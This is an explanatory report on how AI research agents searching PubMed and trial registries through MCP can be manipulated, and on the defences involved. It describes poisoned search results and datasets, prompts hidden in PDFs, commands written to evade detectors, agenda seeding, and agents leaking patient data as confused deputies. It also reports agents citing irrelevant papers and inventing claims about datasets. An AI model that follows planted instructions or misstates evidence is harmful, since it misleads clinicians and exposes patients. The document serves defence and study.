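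The researchers then simulated an attack by altering search results before they reached the agent, which kept the false text off the real web. As few as 13 words on one page could be enough for the attack to work. Agents retrieved the attacker's text in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic, and according to the abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited it. The introduction instead gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that mentioned the promoted product when the agent had retrieved the altered text. If the introduction is right, multiplying the two ranges gives a success rate of roughly 22% to 39% across all runs.

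In a separate test with 460 questions about high-risk supplements, altering one page could lead agents to recommend a nonexistent compound 10% of the time. Dropping all pages written by the public blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov don't let visitors add comments to a record, so this attack would need a web search tool in the same session. But agents searching these databases probably also rely on a few records. Agents answering different questions about a rare disease will keep finding the same review article, and an error in it could affect all their answers.

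A false record can also change what the agent searches for next. If the trial records where the coordinator's agent found the term "PARP inhibitors" had also contained a false claim about a blood marker, the agent might well have searched PubMed for the marker too.

In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this effect with sets of five false documents. Each document argues from an uncontroversial premise to a false claim, and later documents build on the conclusions of earlier ones, so together they look like several sources that agree. The researchers added them to the search results of gpt-researcher, an open research agent, for 25 questions. The documents still had to outrank genuine pages to reach the model that wrote the report.

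To measure the damage, Pan and colleagues extracted 30 claims from each report and checked which ones matched the false documents. They weighted a plain factual claim at 4 and a claim that frames the whole topic at 8, with other kinds in between. With all five documents in the web results, matching claims made up 26.4% of the total weight. That share was only 14.2% for questions that compared methods, which is mildly reassuring for a coordinator comparing trials.

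When the agent searched in more rounds, the total damage stayed about the same, but the slant moved from open framing into statements that looked like facts, which a reader would find harder to notice. As a defence, the researchers repeated the user's original question each time the agent planned its next searches. On ten questions, this cut the weighted share from 38.5% to 18.3%, and the reports scored higher for usefulness. The defence removes no documents, but it could discourage useful searches that stray from the original question.

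False data can mislead agents as well as false prose can. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered real datasets, added misleading descriptions, and put them on platforms such as GitHub and Kaggle. The copies were private but appeared public to the agents being tested. The researchers then asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to investigate five topics, without mentioning any dataset.

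The agents retrieved the altered data in 84.2% of 450 runs. In 49.6%, the final report contained the false finding with no caveat, and the agents flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Some criticised the genuine dataset instead, and some described a fake one as pre-registered, although its description did not include that claim. The topics, which included hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, were not biomedical, so the rates may not apply to medicine.

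Gyevnár and colleagues warned the agents about poisoning and had them look for papers that used the dataset, signs that other people trusted it, odd statistics and related datasets. With this defence, no run ended in a false finding stated without a caveat, though the agents still used the altered data in 40% of runs. When the researchers only told the agents to be rigorous scientists, 16.7% of runs still ended in such a finding.

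The two most useful signals were simple statistical anomalies and disagreement with related datasets. A trial of a new drug may have no related data and no papers that use it yet, so an audit like this might flag honest early results.

### What can an agent check in PubMed and the registries?

Biomedical databases record more about a study's origin than most websites do, and an agent can use that information to screen what it retrieves. The table shows how five strict rules would apply to the second bixonimania preprint and the *Cureus* article if a search returned both.

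| Rule | Fake preprint | *Cureus* article | Genuine evidence the rule would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop retracted or withdrawn work | Passes until 10 April 2026 | Passes until 30 March 2026 | Sound data in papers retracted for other faults |
| Keep only randomised trials and systematic reviews | Passes if the agent accepts its label | Excluded | Case reports and small studies, often much of what exists on a rare disease |
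| Drop preprints | Excluded | Passes | The newest results |
| Keep only trials registered before they began | Excluded, as it gives no registration number | Excluded, as it isn't a trial | Observational studies and many older trials |
| Keep only papers that match their registry entry | Excluded, as it has no entry | Excluded, as it cites no entry | Trials that changed their plans for good reasons |

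PubMed gives each retraction notice its own record, with the publication type "Retraction of Publication", and labels the original article "Retracted Publication". For example, *Retraction* (Alnooh, Al Furaikh and colleagues, 2024) is the notice for a *Cureus* case report about a misdiagnosed heel problem. An agent can use these labels only if the MCP server returns them with the abstract. A hospital that keeps its own copies of articles also has to refresh them, because a copy made before the retraction would lack the label.

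This check excludes little evidence, but it catches a paper only after the paper has been retracted. The *Cureus* article was available for 16 months before its retraction, and a retraction does not flag other papers that repeated the claim. Dropping the article also discards observations on 250 patients, nearly all of them unrelated to bixonimania. An agent could exclude such a paper from its conclusions but still tell the coordinator that it exists and why the journal retracted it.

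A publication type describes a study's design, and a fabricated trial can have the same design as a real one. A hospital could also filter by journal. *Cureus is a very strange journal* (2026) relays a report that Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, removed *Cureus* from it. The journal had retracted about 125 papers since late 2022. Excluding the journal would have kept bixonimania out, but it would also have excluded all the sound papers *Cureus* has published. The Tin Man report would still have passed because it appeared elsewhere.

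An agent can also use the trial registry to check whether a paper departs from the trial's original plan. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has made registration before the first patient enrols a condition of publication. If the registry entry is older than the trial, the agent can compare the original main outcome, time points and planned number of participants with those in the paper. A changed main outcome may mean that the researchers picked a better-looking result afterwards.

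A fraudulent sponsor can still register a trial on time, and the sponsor often writes both the registry entry and the paper, so agreement between them shows only that they are consistent. Most registry entries have no posted results, so the agent can usually compare the paper with the registered plan but not with a second account of the findings. The agent should note a mismatch in its answer rather than drop the trial without telling the coordinator.

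If the agent ignored all preprints, a coordinator looking for recent trials could miss results for months, because some may be available only as preprints. The agent could instead use preprints as leads but not base a treatment claim on one alone. It would also have to check where each claim came from. An agent that only counted sources would have found four or five for bixonimania (two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article), although one team had invented the disease and *Cureus* had only repeated it. Following the reference in the *Cureus* article would have led the agent to the "made-up individuals". These checks take extra tool calls, but the agent doesn't have to exclude any evidence.

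### Real identifiers attached to the wrong papers

An agent can also misrepresent the literature even when every paper is sound, by citing papers that don't support its claims. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saglain (2026) tested two small Gemini models on 100 biomedical claims that experts had already checked against the literature. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported each claim and cite papers by PMID, PubMed's record number.

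Without a search tool, the models cited 335 PMIDs, of which 327 exist. A judge model from a different family rated only three of those 327 as relevant. One model cited a paper on eyeglasses for children to support a claim about immune signalling. Software that checked only whether the PMIDs were real would have passed almost all of the citations.

When the models could write their own PubMed searches, the share of relevant citations rose to 67%, and they almost never cited a paper they hadn't retrieved. The judge counted a paper as relevant if it could plausibly support or refute the claim, so the share that backed up the model's verdict may be lower than 67%.

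Before any filtering, the models' searches found a paper the experts had chosen for only 19% to 20% of the claims that had such evidence. Pasting the claim into PubMed, with common words removed, found one for 6%. When Saglain supplied the right abstracts directly, accuracy rose from 62% to 86% for one model and 79% for the other. The searches may have found other papers that were just as good, so 19% to 20% is a lower bound on useful retrieval. Even so, strict exclusion rules would shrink an already incomplete set of papers.

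Checking each citation for relevance can remove good ones. In a control test, Saglain's judge rejected all 25 deliberately mismatched abstracts, but also 4 of 25 that the experts had chosen. If that rate held more widely, automatic deletion would remove about one in six good citations. Marking the doubtful ones and showing the coordinator the relevant passage would avoid that loss, but somebody would have to read them.

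## What does MCP's access control cover?

MCP's access rules cover who may use a server and what each user may do there. For the coordinator, they mainly protect the patient's record. They matter much less for PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov, which anyone may read, and they don't cover what a retrieved record contains.

Authentication establishes who someone is, for example with a password, while authorization determines what that person may do. Under OAuth, the sign-in standard, the user approves an application once, and the application receives an access token, which it sends with its requests instead of a password. Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions. A hospital might define `patient:read` for opening records and `notes:write` for adding notes. An agent whose token has only `patient:read` could read a record but not change it.

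### How a client gets access to a remote server

Suppose the coordinator connects the agent to the hospital's record server for the first time. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out the steps for servers that clients reach over HTTP:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The record server refuses it with HTTP status 401 and should list the scopes the client needs.
2. The client fetches a metadata document from the record server, which gives the address of the authorization server. This is the system that signs users in and issues tokens, and it may belong to the hospital or to an outside company.
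3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, usually with the web address of a file that gives its name and the addresses where it can receive replies.
4. The client opens a browser page where the coordinator signs in and approves the scopes. The authorization server sends back a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. In both requests the client has to name the record server as the place where it will use the token.
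5. The client repeats its original request with the token. The record server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server.
6. The record server compares the token's scopes with the requested operation. If they are insufficient, it should refuse with status 403 and list what is missing.

If the agent tried to add a note with a read-only token, the refusal might look like this in shortened form:

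```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="patient:read notes:write"
```

The client can then ask the coordinator to approve the extra scope and try again.

The scope check can limit the damage from prompt injection because it doesn't depend on the model. If an agent with a read-only token obeyed an instruction to write a false note in the patient's record, the attempt would fail at step 6. The coordinator could still undo this protection by approving the extra scope, which is easy to do without much thought mid-task.

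Scopes can also be too broad. `patient:read` might cover every patient the coordinator is allowed to see, even if the task concerns only one. If the server's first refusal lists no scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's metadata, because a general-purpose client can't judge which ones it needs. MCP's *Security Best Practices* therefore warns developers against publishing every possible scope in the metadata. A record server that does so could give a search agent write access at the first sign-in.

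### Optional authorization and local servers

MCP does not require any of these steps. Authorization was optional in the November 2025 specification and is still optional in the late 2026 version. A remote server that uses authorization "should" follow the flow above, which in standards language is a strong recommendation.

The flow does not apply to servers that run on the same computer as the client and exchange messages with it through standard input and output. These servers should take their credentials from the environment, which is a group of settings the user supplies when the program starts. A community PubMed server on the coordinator's laptop might get an API key this way.

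Running a server locally avoids sending queries through an intermediary, but the server's code runs with the same privileges as the client. Without further restrictions, a malicious package could read the coordinator's files. MCP recommends running local servers in a sandbox and requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command before running it.

### Four revisions

MCP names each version of its specification by date.

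| Revision | Main changes to access control |
|---|---|
| 2025-03-26 | An authorization framework based on OAuth, and tool annotations |
| 2025-06-18 | A clear role for MCP servers within OAuth, and tokens for one named server |
| 2025-11-25 | More ways to find the authorization server, and requests for extra scopes when a task needs them |
| 2026-07-28 | Checks on which authorization server sent a reply, credentials that work with only one authorization server, and no protocol sessions |

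The June 2025 revision made an MCP server an OAuth "resource server", which accepts tokens issued by an authorization server. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Spec Updates from June 2025* explains that the client names the target server, which is meant to prevent token misuse. A token for the record server should therefore not work at the hospital's email server.

The July 2026 revision addresses the mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server could trick a client into sending it a code from an honest one. A client may deal with many authorization servers, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 MCP servers in the company's directory. If a reply includes the sender's identity, the client must now compare it with the one it recorded earlier. Honest servers "should" include their identity but don't have to, and the check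 doesn't protect users of those that leave it out.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and finds no fundamentally new authorization concepts among them, which seems right. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, say the revision forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1 and to PKCE, which stops a thief from using an intercepted authorization code. However, the November 2025 text already required both wherever a server used authorization.

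### Access through the hospital's own sign-in

In the standard flow, each employee approves each server. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say this suits large organisations poorly, because nobody can enforce a common policy and staff may connect personal accounts to work tools. Their optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, has been stable since June 2026. It moves the decision to the organisation's identity provider, the system staff already use to sign in.

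An administrator approves a server once, and the identity provider grants each person access according to their groups and role. When a user signs in, the client receives a signed statement of the user's identity and exchanges it for an access token, so the user doesn't see a separate consent page for each server. A hospital could give trial coordinators access to the record server and withdraw it when they change jobs.

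The extension also puts access decisions for all connectors in one audit trail. This trail shows who was allowed to connect, so the hospital would still need its own record of what the agent searched for. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Claude and Visual Studio Code were early clients. The servers in the announcement are for general business tools such as Asana, Atlassian and Figma, and none are for medical record systems or literature databases.

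### Public databases and API keys

PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov have no secret records for OAuth to protect. The operator of an MCP server may still want users to sign in, perhaps to charge them or to keep strangers from using up its capacity. But the coordinator's token would only show that the coordinator is allowed to search. An authorised search could still return a planted record.

NCBI uses API keys mainly to manage load, not to secure PubMed. It returns an error to any IP address that sends its E-utilities more than 3 requests per second without a key. With a key, the default limit is 10 requests per second. Users can create a key through an NCBI account, and the National Library of Medicine may grant a higher limit to those who write in with a reason.

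NCBI's *New API Keys for the E-utilities* (2017) lists security among the reasons for introducing keys, by which it means protecting the service from attacks and abuse. Someone who plants an abstract doesn't need to send the E-utilities any requests, because the agent fetches the text at an ordinary pace. Many agents also don't need a key. According to Glama's *NCBI API Key Setup Guide*, one MCP server for NCBI's databases works without any configuration.

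NCBI also asks developers to register their software's name and an email address. This identifies the requesting program but does not verify the text NCBI returns.

The limits could still affect a hospital's agents because NCBI counts requests by IP address, so colleagues searching from the same address may share one allowance. If several agents search at once, some may receive error messages instead of abstracts, and an answer based on the remaining results could be incomplete.

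OAuth matters much more for the systems a hospital connects alongside these databases. A subscription journal has to check whether the reader's institution has paid. A trial-management system may hold enrolment figures and unpublished protocols, and the record server holds patients' histories. Without authorization checks, anyone who can reach these servers might be able to read their contents.

### The confused deputy

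A confused deputy is a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The coordinator's agent can become one. The coordinator is allowed to read the patient's record and has given the agent a token to do so, but the sponsor of a listed trial has no right to read it. If the agent follows the sponsor's planted sentence and puts the patient's history in a search query, both servers still receive valid requests.

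Model Context Protocol uses the term for a narrower attack on proxy servers, which connect MCP clients to another company's service. For example, a hospital might use a proxy to reach a subscription journal:

1. The coordinator approves the proxy's access to the journal, and the journal's authorization server leaves a cookie in the browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and sends the coordinator a link.
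3. When the coordinator clicks it, the journal's authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent page. It can't tell the clients apart because the proxy uses the same client ID for all of them.
4. The proxy sends an access code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the journal as the coordinator.

To prevent this, the proxy must get the user's consent separately for each client before it contacts the journal. This works because the proxy can detect that the attacker's client is new. Separate consent would not stop an attack through the planted sentence, because the coordinator chose and approved the client that carries it out.

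### Why a server may not pass tokens on

An MCP server often has to contact another system to answer a request. For instance, the hospital's record server might look up appointments in a separate scheduling system. MCP forbids the record server from forwarding the coordinator's token to that system, so it must obtain a separate token. The record server must also reject any token issued for use elsewhere.

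If several systems accepted the same token, an attacker who broke into one could use the token at the others. Forwarding a token also makes logs less reliable, since the scheduling system might attribute a request to the wrong source and investigators would struggle to reconstruct what happened. Forwarding can bypass controls on the MCP server, such as request limits.

The ban covers tokens but not the data the agent obtains with them, so the model can still include that data in a request to another server.

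### Tool annotations

A server can use four true-or-false annotations to describe how each of its tools behaves. If the server leaves one out, the client should assume its default value.

| Annotation | What it describes | Default | Accurate value for a PubMed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | True |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | Not relevant, as it changes nothing |
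| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | True |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True | True, because outsiders write the abstracts |

By default, a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data, may cause harm if repeated, and reaches the outside world. According to MCP's maintainers, many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

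The last annotation, `openWorldHint`, is safer set to true for a literature search, because thousands of strangers write the text in PubMed and the maintainers describe anything external as a possible source of untrusted content. A developer could easily set it to false, since the maintainers advise that value for tools with a closed domain, and a developer might reasonably think of PubMed as one closed database.

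MCP's maintainers call tool annotations hints because a server can label its tools falsely. A malicious tool could carry the read-only label and still delete files. While reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information that it can't trust. The eventual compromise requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

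Even accurate tool annotations "aren't enforcement", in the words of MCP's maintainers. A client might use them to decide when to ask for confirmation, but the server's code determines what the tool does. They also don't help the model resist instructions injected into an abstract. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

They also suggest that a host could combine annotations with other information in a rule, such as one that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. In the coordinator's session, this rule would prevent the leak but also block the trial search, because the agent reads the patient's record first. The hospital would have to reorder the work or allow exceptions.

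By March 2026, contributors had made five proposals for new annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote one that would add labels for trust and sensitivity. These labels could help a host detect the lethal trifecta, but an untrusted server could falsify them too.

### The NSA's criticisms

In May 2026 the NSA argued that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed, and named queries to electronic health records among the sensitive uses. Much of its criticism concerns access control. It reports that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often don't distinguish users who may read data from those who may change or delete it. The agency gives no figures, so it isn't clear how common either fault is.

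The maintainers published the next revision two months later. They had locked its release candidate on 21 May, so its overlap with the NSA's list is probably due more to shared concerns than to a response to the agency.

| The NSA's criticism | Relevant change by July 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication is optional | None | A server may still accept requests from anyone |
| Components can't exchange role-based permissions | None in the core protocol; the enterprise extension grants access by group and role | Each server has to enforce roles for its own tools |
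| A trusted server can gain new capabilities without approval | Tool lists have an expiry time and should keep a stable order | Clients don't have to ask the user again |
| Sessions and tokens lack protection | No protocol sessions, and credentials that work with only one authorization server | A thief can generally use a stolen access token until it expires |
| Logs are poor or missing | A common way to trace a request across systems | Operators decide what to log and how long to keep it |

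The clearest improvement is the removal of sessions, which means an attacker can no longer impersonate a user by stealing an MCP session identifier. The NSA was also concerned that servers could send requests to clients. Under the July revision, a server may request something from the user only while it is processing a request from that user's client.

The November 2025 MCP specification already required authorization servers to replace refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials used to obtain new access tokens, for clients that can't store a secret securely. The NSA therefore slightly overstated its criticism when it wrote that the core specification did not mandate any management of a token's life cycle. The agency's broader concern was fair, because the specification only recommended short lifetimes for access tokens.

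The revision offers the least protection against changes to a trusted server. A stable order makes it easier for a client to compare today's tool list with yesterday's and notice a new description. But the Model Context Protocol list of changes includes no requirement that clients make this comparison or show the user the result. The fact-of-the-day attack described earlier, in which a server replaced its harmless description after approval, would still work on a client that didn't check.

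If every system supports tracing, a hospital investigating an incident could follow one tool call from the AI application through the MCP server to the database. The trace would show that a search followed the retrieval of a particular trial record, but not whether a sentence in that record caused the search.

### New duties for developers

Developers now have to protect the identifiers that servers use to keep state between calls. If the record server saves a shortlist of trials for each patient and numbers the lists in order, someone who received list 1042 could ask for list 1043 and see another patient's trials. The Model Context Protocol therefore forbids servers from accepting an identifier as proof of identity, and recommends random identifiers, each tied to the signed-in user.

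Random identifiers alone may not be enough, because a planted instruction could lead the model to put one in a search query. If the record server also checks the user, a leaked identifier is of little use to anyone else.

Zavodchik and colleagues, of the security company Akamai, list several other duties for servers. A server must not trust a claim such as "role: physician" in the unverified `_meta` block, because any client could then give itself more access. It must also reject a request whose header and body name different tools. Otherwise, a hospital gateway that reads only headers might let through a forbidden call labelled as a permitted search.

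Two optional features need additional safeguards. MCP Apps lets a server display interactive panels inside the AI application. An attacker who stored a malicious script in the server's data could use a panel to show a fake form. Hosts must isolate the panels, but a convincing form could still collect whatever the coordinator types into it. Tasks lets a client start a long job and disconnect, so a server needs limits to stop one user from exhausting its capacity.

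Zavodchik and colleagues describe this as a shift of responsibility from the protocol to developers. Akamai sells protection for such systems, and the researchers wrote before the final release, but their technical points agree with the official guidance. For stored state, the shift is smaller than their description suggests, because servers already had to issue and protect session identifiers.

### Agents that work without a user present

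According to the November 2026 Model Context Protocol roadmap, authorization still "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". If a hospital automatically matched its whole patient list against new trials every night, nobody would be there to give consent. The maintainers say existing servers often rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens for such work, which an attacker could easily use if they were stolen.

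MCP's maintainers plan to define how an agent can prove its own identity and act for an absent user. They also want to finish the specification for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which makes a stolen token useless on its own by requiring the client to show that it holds a private key. They are aiming for a release on 30 March 2027 but do not present the roadmap as a firm commitment.

One problem they hope to address is how to give an agent less authority than the agent that started it. If this works, the hospital could let one agent read the patient's record and have another, which can't access the record, read what sponsors have written in the registry.

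## How well do filters and model training stop injected instructions?

MCP's access rules determine whether the coordinator's agent may run a search, but they don't check the text that comes back. Several defences are meant to stop the model from following instructions in that text. The host can mark retrieved text as data, or scan it before the model reads it. The model's developer can also train it to give tool results less authority than the user.

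Filters and model training stop many attacks, but neither is reliable enough to use alone. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 128 studies from before August 2025. Methods that process the input before it reaches the model detected 60% to 80% of attacks. Changes to the system's architecture gave up to 95% protection, but only against known patterns. These figures are rough because the field has few standard tests.

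### Marking retrieved text as data

The simplest defence is for the host to put delimiters before and after each tool result and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This is easy in MCP because the host can identify which text came from a server. But an attacker who knows the closing delimiter can put a copy of it in an abstract, and the model may treat the rest of the abstract as the user's words. The host can prevent this by generating new random delimiters for each request.

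Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the marking to the whole text. One version replaces spaces with an unusual character, so a criterion would read `exclude^patients^with^prior^platinum^therapy`. Another encodes the text, for example in Base64, which a capable model can decode. Because every word is marked, the attacker has no single boundary to fake. Encoding is riskier in medicine, though, because a weaker model may make decoding errors, and a misread dose could do more harm than the attack.

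Marking shows the model which text came from outside, but the model can still follow instructions in that text. In the test on medical manuscripts described earlier, a warning to disregard embedded recommendations had only a modest effect. That warning was used without markers on the text, so spotlighting might work better.

### Classifiers that scan tool results

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that estimates how likely a text is to contain an injected instruction. If that estimate is above a set threshold, the host can block the record, cut out the passage or ask the user. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless records.

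A general-purpose language model can also detect injected commands. Zhou and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek as the AI reviewer of 100 papers that each contained a strong injected command. When the model checked for injections and scored the paper in one step, it detected the injection in 99 papers. The average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 for clean papers. But 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points too high, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points too low.

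Separating detection from scoring worked better. A detector found the injected text, the software removed it, and a reviewer scored what was left. The detector caught 97% of the injections once its prompt included the role of a reviewer. Only three papers then scored far too high, and none far too low. A hospital could likewise have one model check the trial records for injected text and another rank the trials.

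Zhou and colleagues then generated commands designed to evade the one-step detector, and its detection rate fell from 99% to 24%. Luo and colleagues report that adaptive attackers, who tailor their text to a defence, have repeatedly broken published defences.

Some manipulation contains no instruction for a classifier to find. Luo and colleagues tested "agenda seeding", in which an attacker introduces an invented measure for comparing products. Across 3,520 simulated research runs, this made the attacker's chosen product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, and injection detection did not stop it. A sponsor could try something similar by describing its drug's results with a new score that no competitor reports.

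### Comparing a PDF's page with its text

If someone hides an instruction in a PDF, the hiding itself is evidence. PhantomLint, Murray's detection software, looks for it in four steps:

1. It extracts the text in blocks and compares them with ten suspicious phrases. An embedding model makes the comparison, so a reworded phrase can also match.
2. For each suspicious block, it makes an image of the part of the page where the block should appear.
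3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR) on the image to find out which words are visible.
4. If suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the image, it reports a hidden prompt.

PhantomLint can detect prompts hidden in many ways, from white text to fonts that draw blank characters. It found the hidden prompts in all 26 of Murray's synthetic documents and all 113 real ones, and it correctly did not flag six documents with visible prompts. The perfect score on real documents slightly overstates its performance, because Murray found many of them by searching for phrases similar to those on PhantomLint's list. That list mostly covers peer review and hiring, so a hospital would need to add phrases about trials and treatments.

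PhantomLint took about 68 seconds per machine-learning paper on a 2021 laptop. That is fast enough for the coordinator's two PMC papers, but 1,000 papers would take about 19 hours.

A detector can also be trained to recognize text hidden in a file. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. Their detector used both the extracted text and features of the file, such as invisible or off-page text. On 2,919 PDFs kept out of training, it caught 971 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean ones. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25.2% of the injected files.

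The researchers discounted another text-only model's perfect score because it depended partly on marker words that their own software had added to the injected files. Their preferred detector did poorly on some kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. For hidden acrostics, in which selected letters spell out a message, it gave the injected file a higher score than its harmless counterpart only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The benchmark includes no real-world PDFs and no attackers who adapt to the detector.

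Neither approach would help much with PubMed abstracts or registry entries, because they rarely contain hidden text. The hospital would have to rely on a text classifier, the approach that did badly here. PromptGuard's 25.2% may not apply to abstracts, however, because some of the benchmark's attacks split the instruction into fragments.

### Ten false alarms for one planted abstract

Suppose a systematic reviewer, whose job is to find every relevant study on a question, uses an agent to screen 1,000 abstracts. One is planted. The detector catches 95% of planted abstracts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. With these illustrative figures, the average result would be:

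| | Abstracts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 1 | 0.95 |
| Honest | 999 | 9.99 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **10.94** |

The detector flags about ten legitimate abstracts for each planted one, so a flagged abstract has about a 9% chance of being planted. If nobody has planted anything, which may well be usual in PubMed, every flag is a false alarm.

Benchmarks contain so many attacks that they can understate the share of a detector's flags that would be false alarms in real use. In the CrackedPDFs test, 93% of the files that the main detector flagged contained injected instructions. If only one file in 1,000 were injected and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag about 40 clean files per 1,000, and only about 2% of the flagged files would be injected.

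The reviewer should not let the agent delete flagged abstracts automatically. Even if only ten out of 1,000 are lost, the errors are unlikely to be random. A filter that reacts to commands will flag more abstracts about dosing schedules and treatment protocols, which could be the subject of the review. If only 20 studies qualify for the final analysis, losing two or three could change its conclusion.

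A person can read 11 abstracts in well under an hour. The reviewer could keep the flagged ones out of the agent's context, read them on PubMed, and decide which to include. Recording each flag and decision would let others check them. A search with 100,000 results would produce about 1,000 false alarms at the same error rate, so a second check would be useful before anyone reads them.

If one of the abstracts contains an instruction to AI systems, the reviewer still has to judge the study, because the instruction doesn't prove that the data are false. The reviewer could report the instruction to the publisher and assess the paper without the agent.

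### Why medical text is hard to filter

Like eligibility criteria, protocol steps for staff and dosing instructions for patients are worded as commands. Even a search for the words "prompt injection" could match an emergency guideline that recommends prompt injection of adrenaline.

A classifier could try to distinguish text addressed to an AI system from text addressed to a doctor or patient. This would catch a crude command, but an attacker can avoid mentioning AI and write the instruction as a criterion. The classifier can also wrongly flag papers that quote commands to AI systems, although PhantomLint should ignore a quotation that is visible on the page.

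Removing a suspicious sentence but keeping the rest of the record can also cause harm. If a filter removed "exclude patients with prior platinum therapy", the agent might recommend the trial to a patient who can't join it, so the host should show the coordinator what the filter removed.

Neither PhantomLint nor CrackedPDFs provides a false-alarm rate for medical text. PhantomLint's rate of about 0.09% comes from machine-learning papers, and the clean files in CrackedPDFs were synthetic documents such as memos, invoices and course handouts. Two of PhantomLint's three false alarms involved OCR errors near non-English characters, so the Greek letters in biomedical papers might cause more false alarms.

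A hospital could measure the false-alarm rate by running the filter on 3,000 sets of eligibility criteria from before 2022. Sponsors then had little reason to write instructions for AI agents, so practically every flag would be a false alarm. If the filter flagged none of them, the true rate for such text would probably be below 0.1%. Papers about prompt injection would need a separate test, since nearly all of them were published later.

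### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy that normally ranks the application developer's instructions first, then the user's, then anything in a tool result. In a typical training example, the user asks for a summary of a document that contains a conflicting command. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and ignoring the command. Two related methods, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model to follow only instructions that arrive in a designated channel.

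This needs no extra work from the hospital and doesn't remove any records. But the model learns the ranking only as a tendency. Unlike an OAuth scope, the ranking has no software to enforce it.

GPT-5's results in Zhou and colleagues' peer-review experiment suggest that training can help a model resist obvious injected orders but may not stop less obvious ones. One injected request for acceptance raised the average score GPT-5 gave by 0.82 points. A longer command that combined a similar request with an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions raised it by only 0.20. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 recognised the obvious order and became more resistant. The detailed outline described earlier had the largest effect of the four fixed commands, perhaps because it looked like ordinary review guidance.

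Trial searches are a worrying case because a planted sentence can look like an ordinary eligibility criterion. The model has to apply a sponsor's rule about prior treatment but ignore a planted instruction about how to rank the trials, even if both are in the same list.

### What do AI companies' own tests show?

AI companies publish some prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. The table combines figures from 2026 system cards, as reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Fable 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for GPT-5.6 Sol.

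| Model | Setting | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 200 |
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 1 |
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 78.6% | Up to 200 |
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% | Up to 200 |
| Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% | 200 per scenario |
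| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Malicious text in content the agent processes | 3.77% | Average over attempts |

Attackers succeed much more often when they can retry. Against Opus 4.6, their success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would reach 86% within ten attempts, so some scenarios probably resisted nearly every attempt while others failed quickly. An average over all attempts can therefore hide a few cases in which the attack almost always works.

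A sponsor would struggle to try 200 versions of a public trial record on a hospital's agent, but could test them privately on the same model first. The success rate after many attempts is therefore probably the better estimate of the risk from a determined attacker, and the single-attempt rate is probably better for a casual one.

OpenAI's results also show that indirect attacks are harder to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and its failure rate on indirect attacks was about 75 times higher. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained through self-play. TechRepublic rightly cautions that these are attack success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

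Fable 5's 0.41% was well below the 2.09% for Opus 4.8 in the same comparison. Both rates are higher than the 0% for the older Opus 4.6 in coding, more likely because the test was harder than because the models got worse. In June, Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. None of the settings in the table is a literature search, so a hospital can't use these rates as estimates for PubMed.

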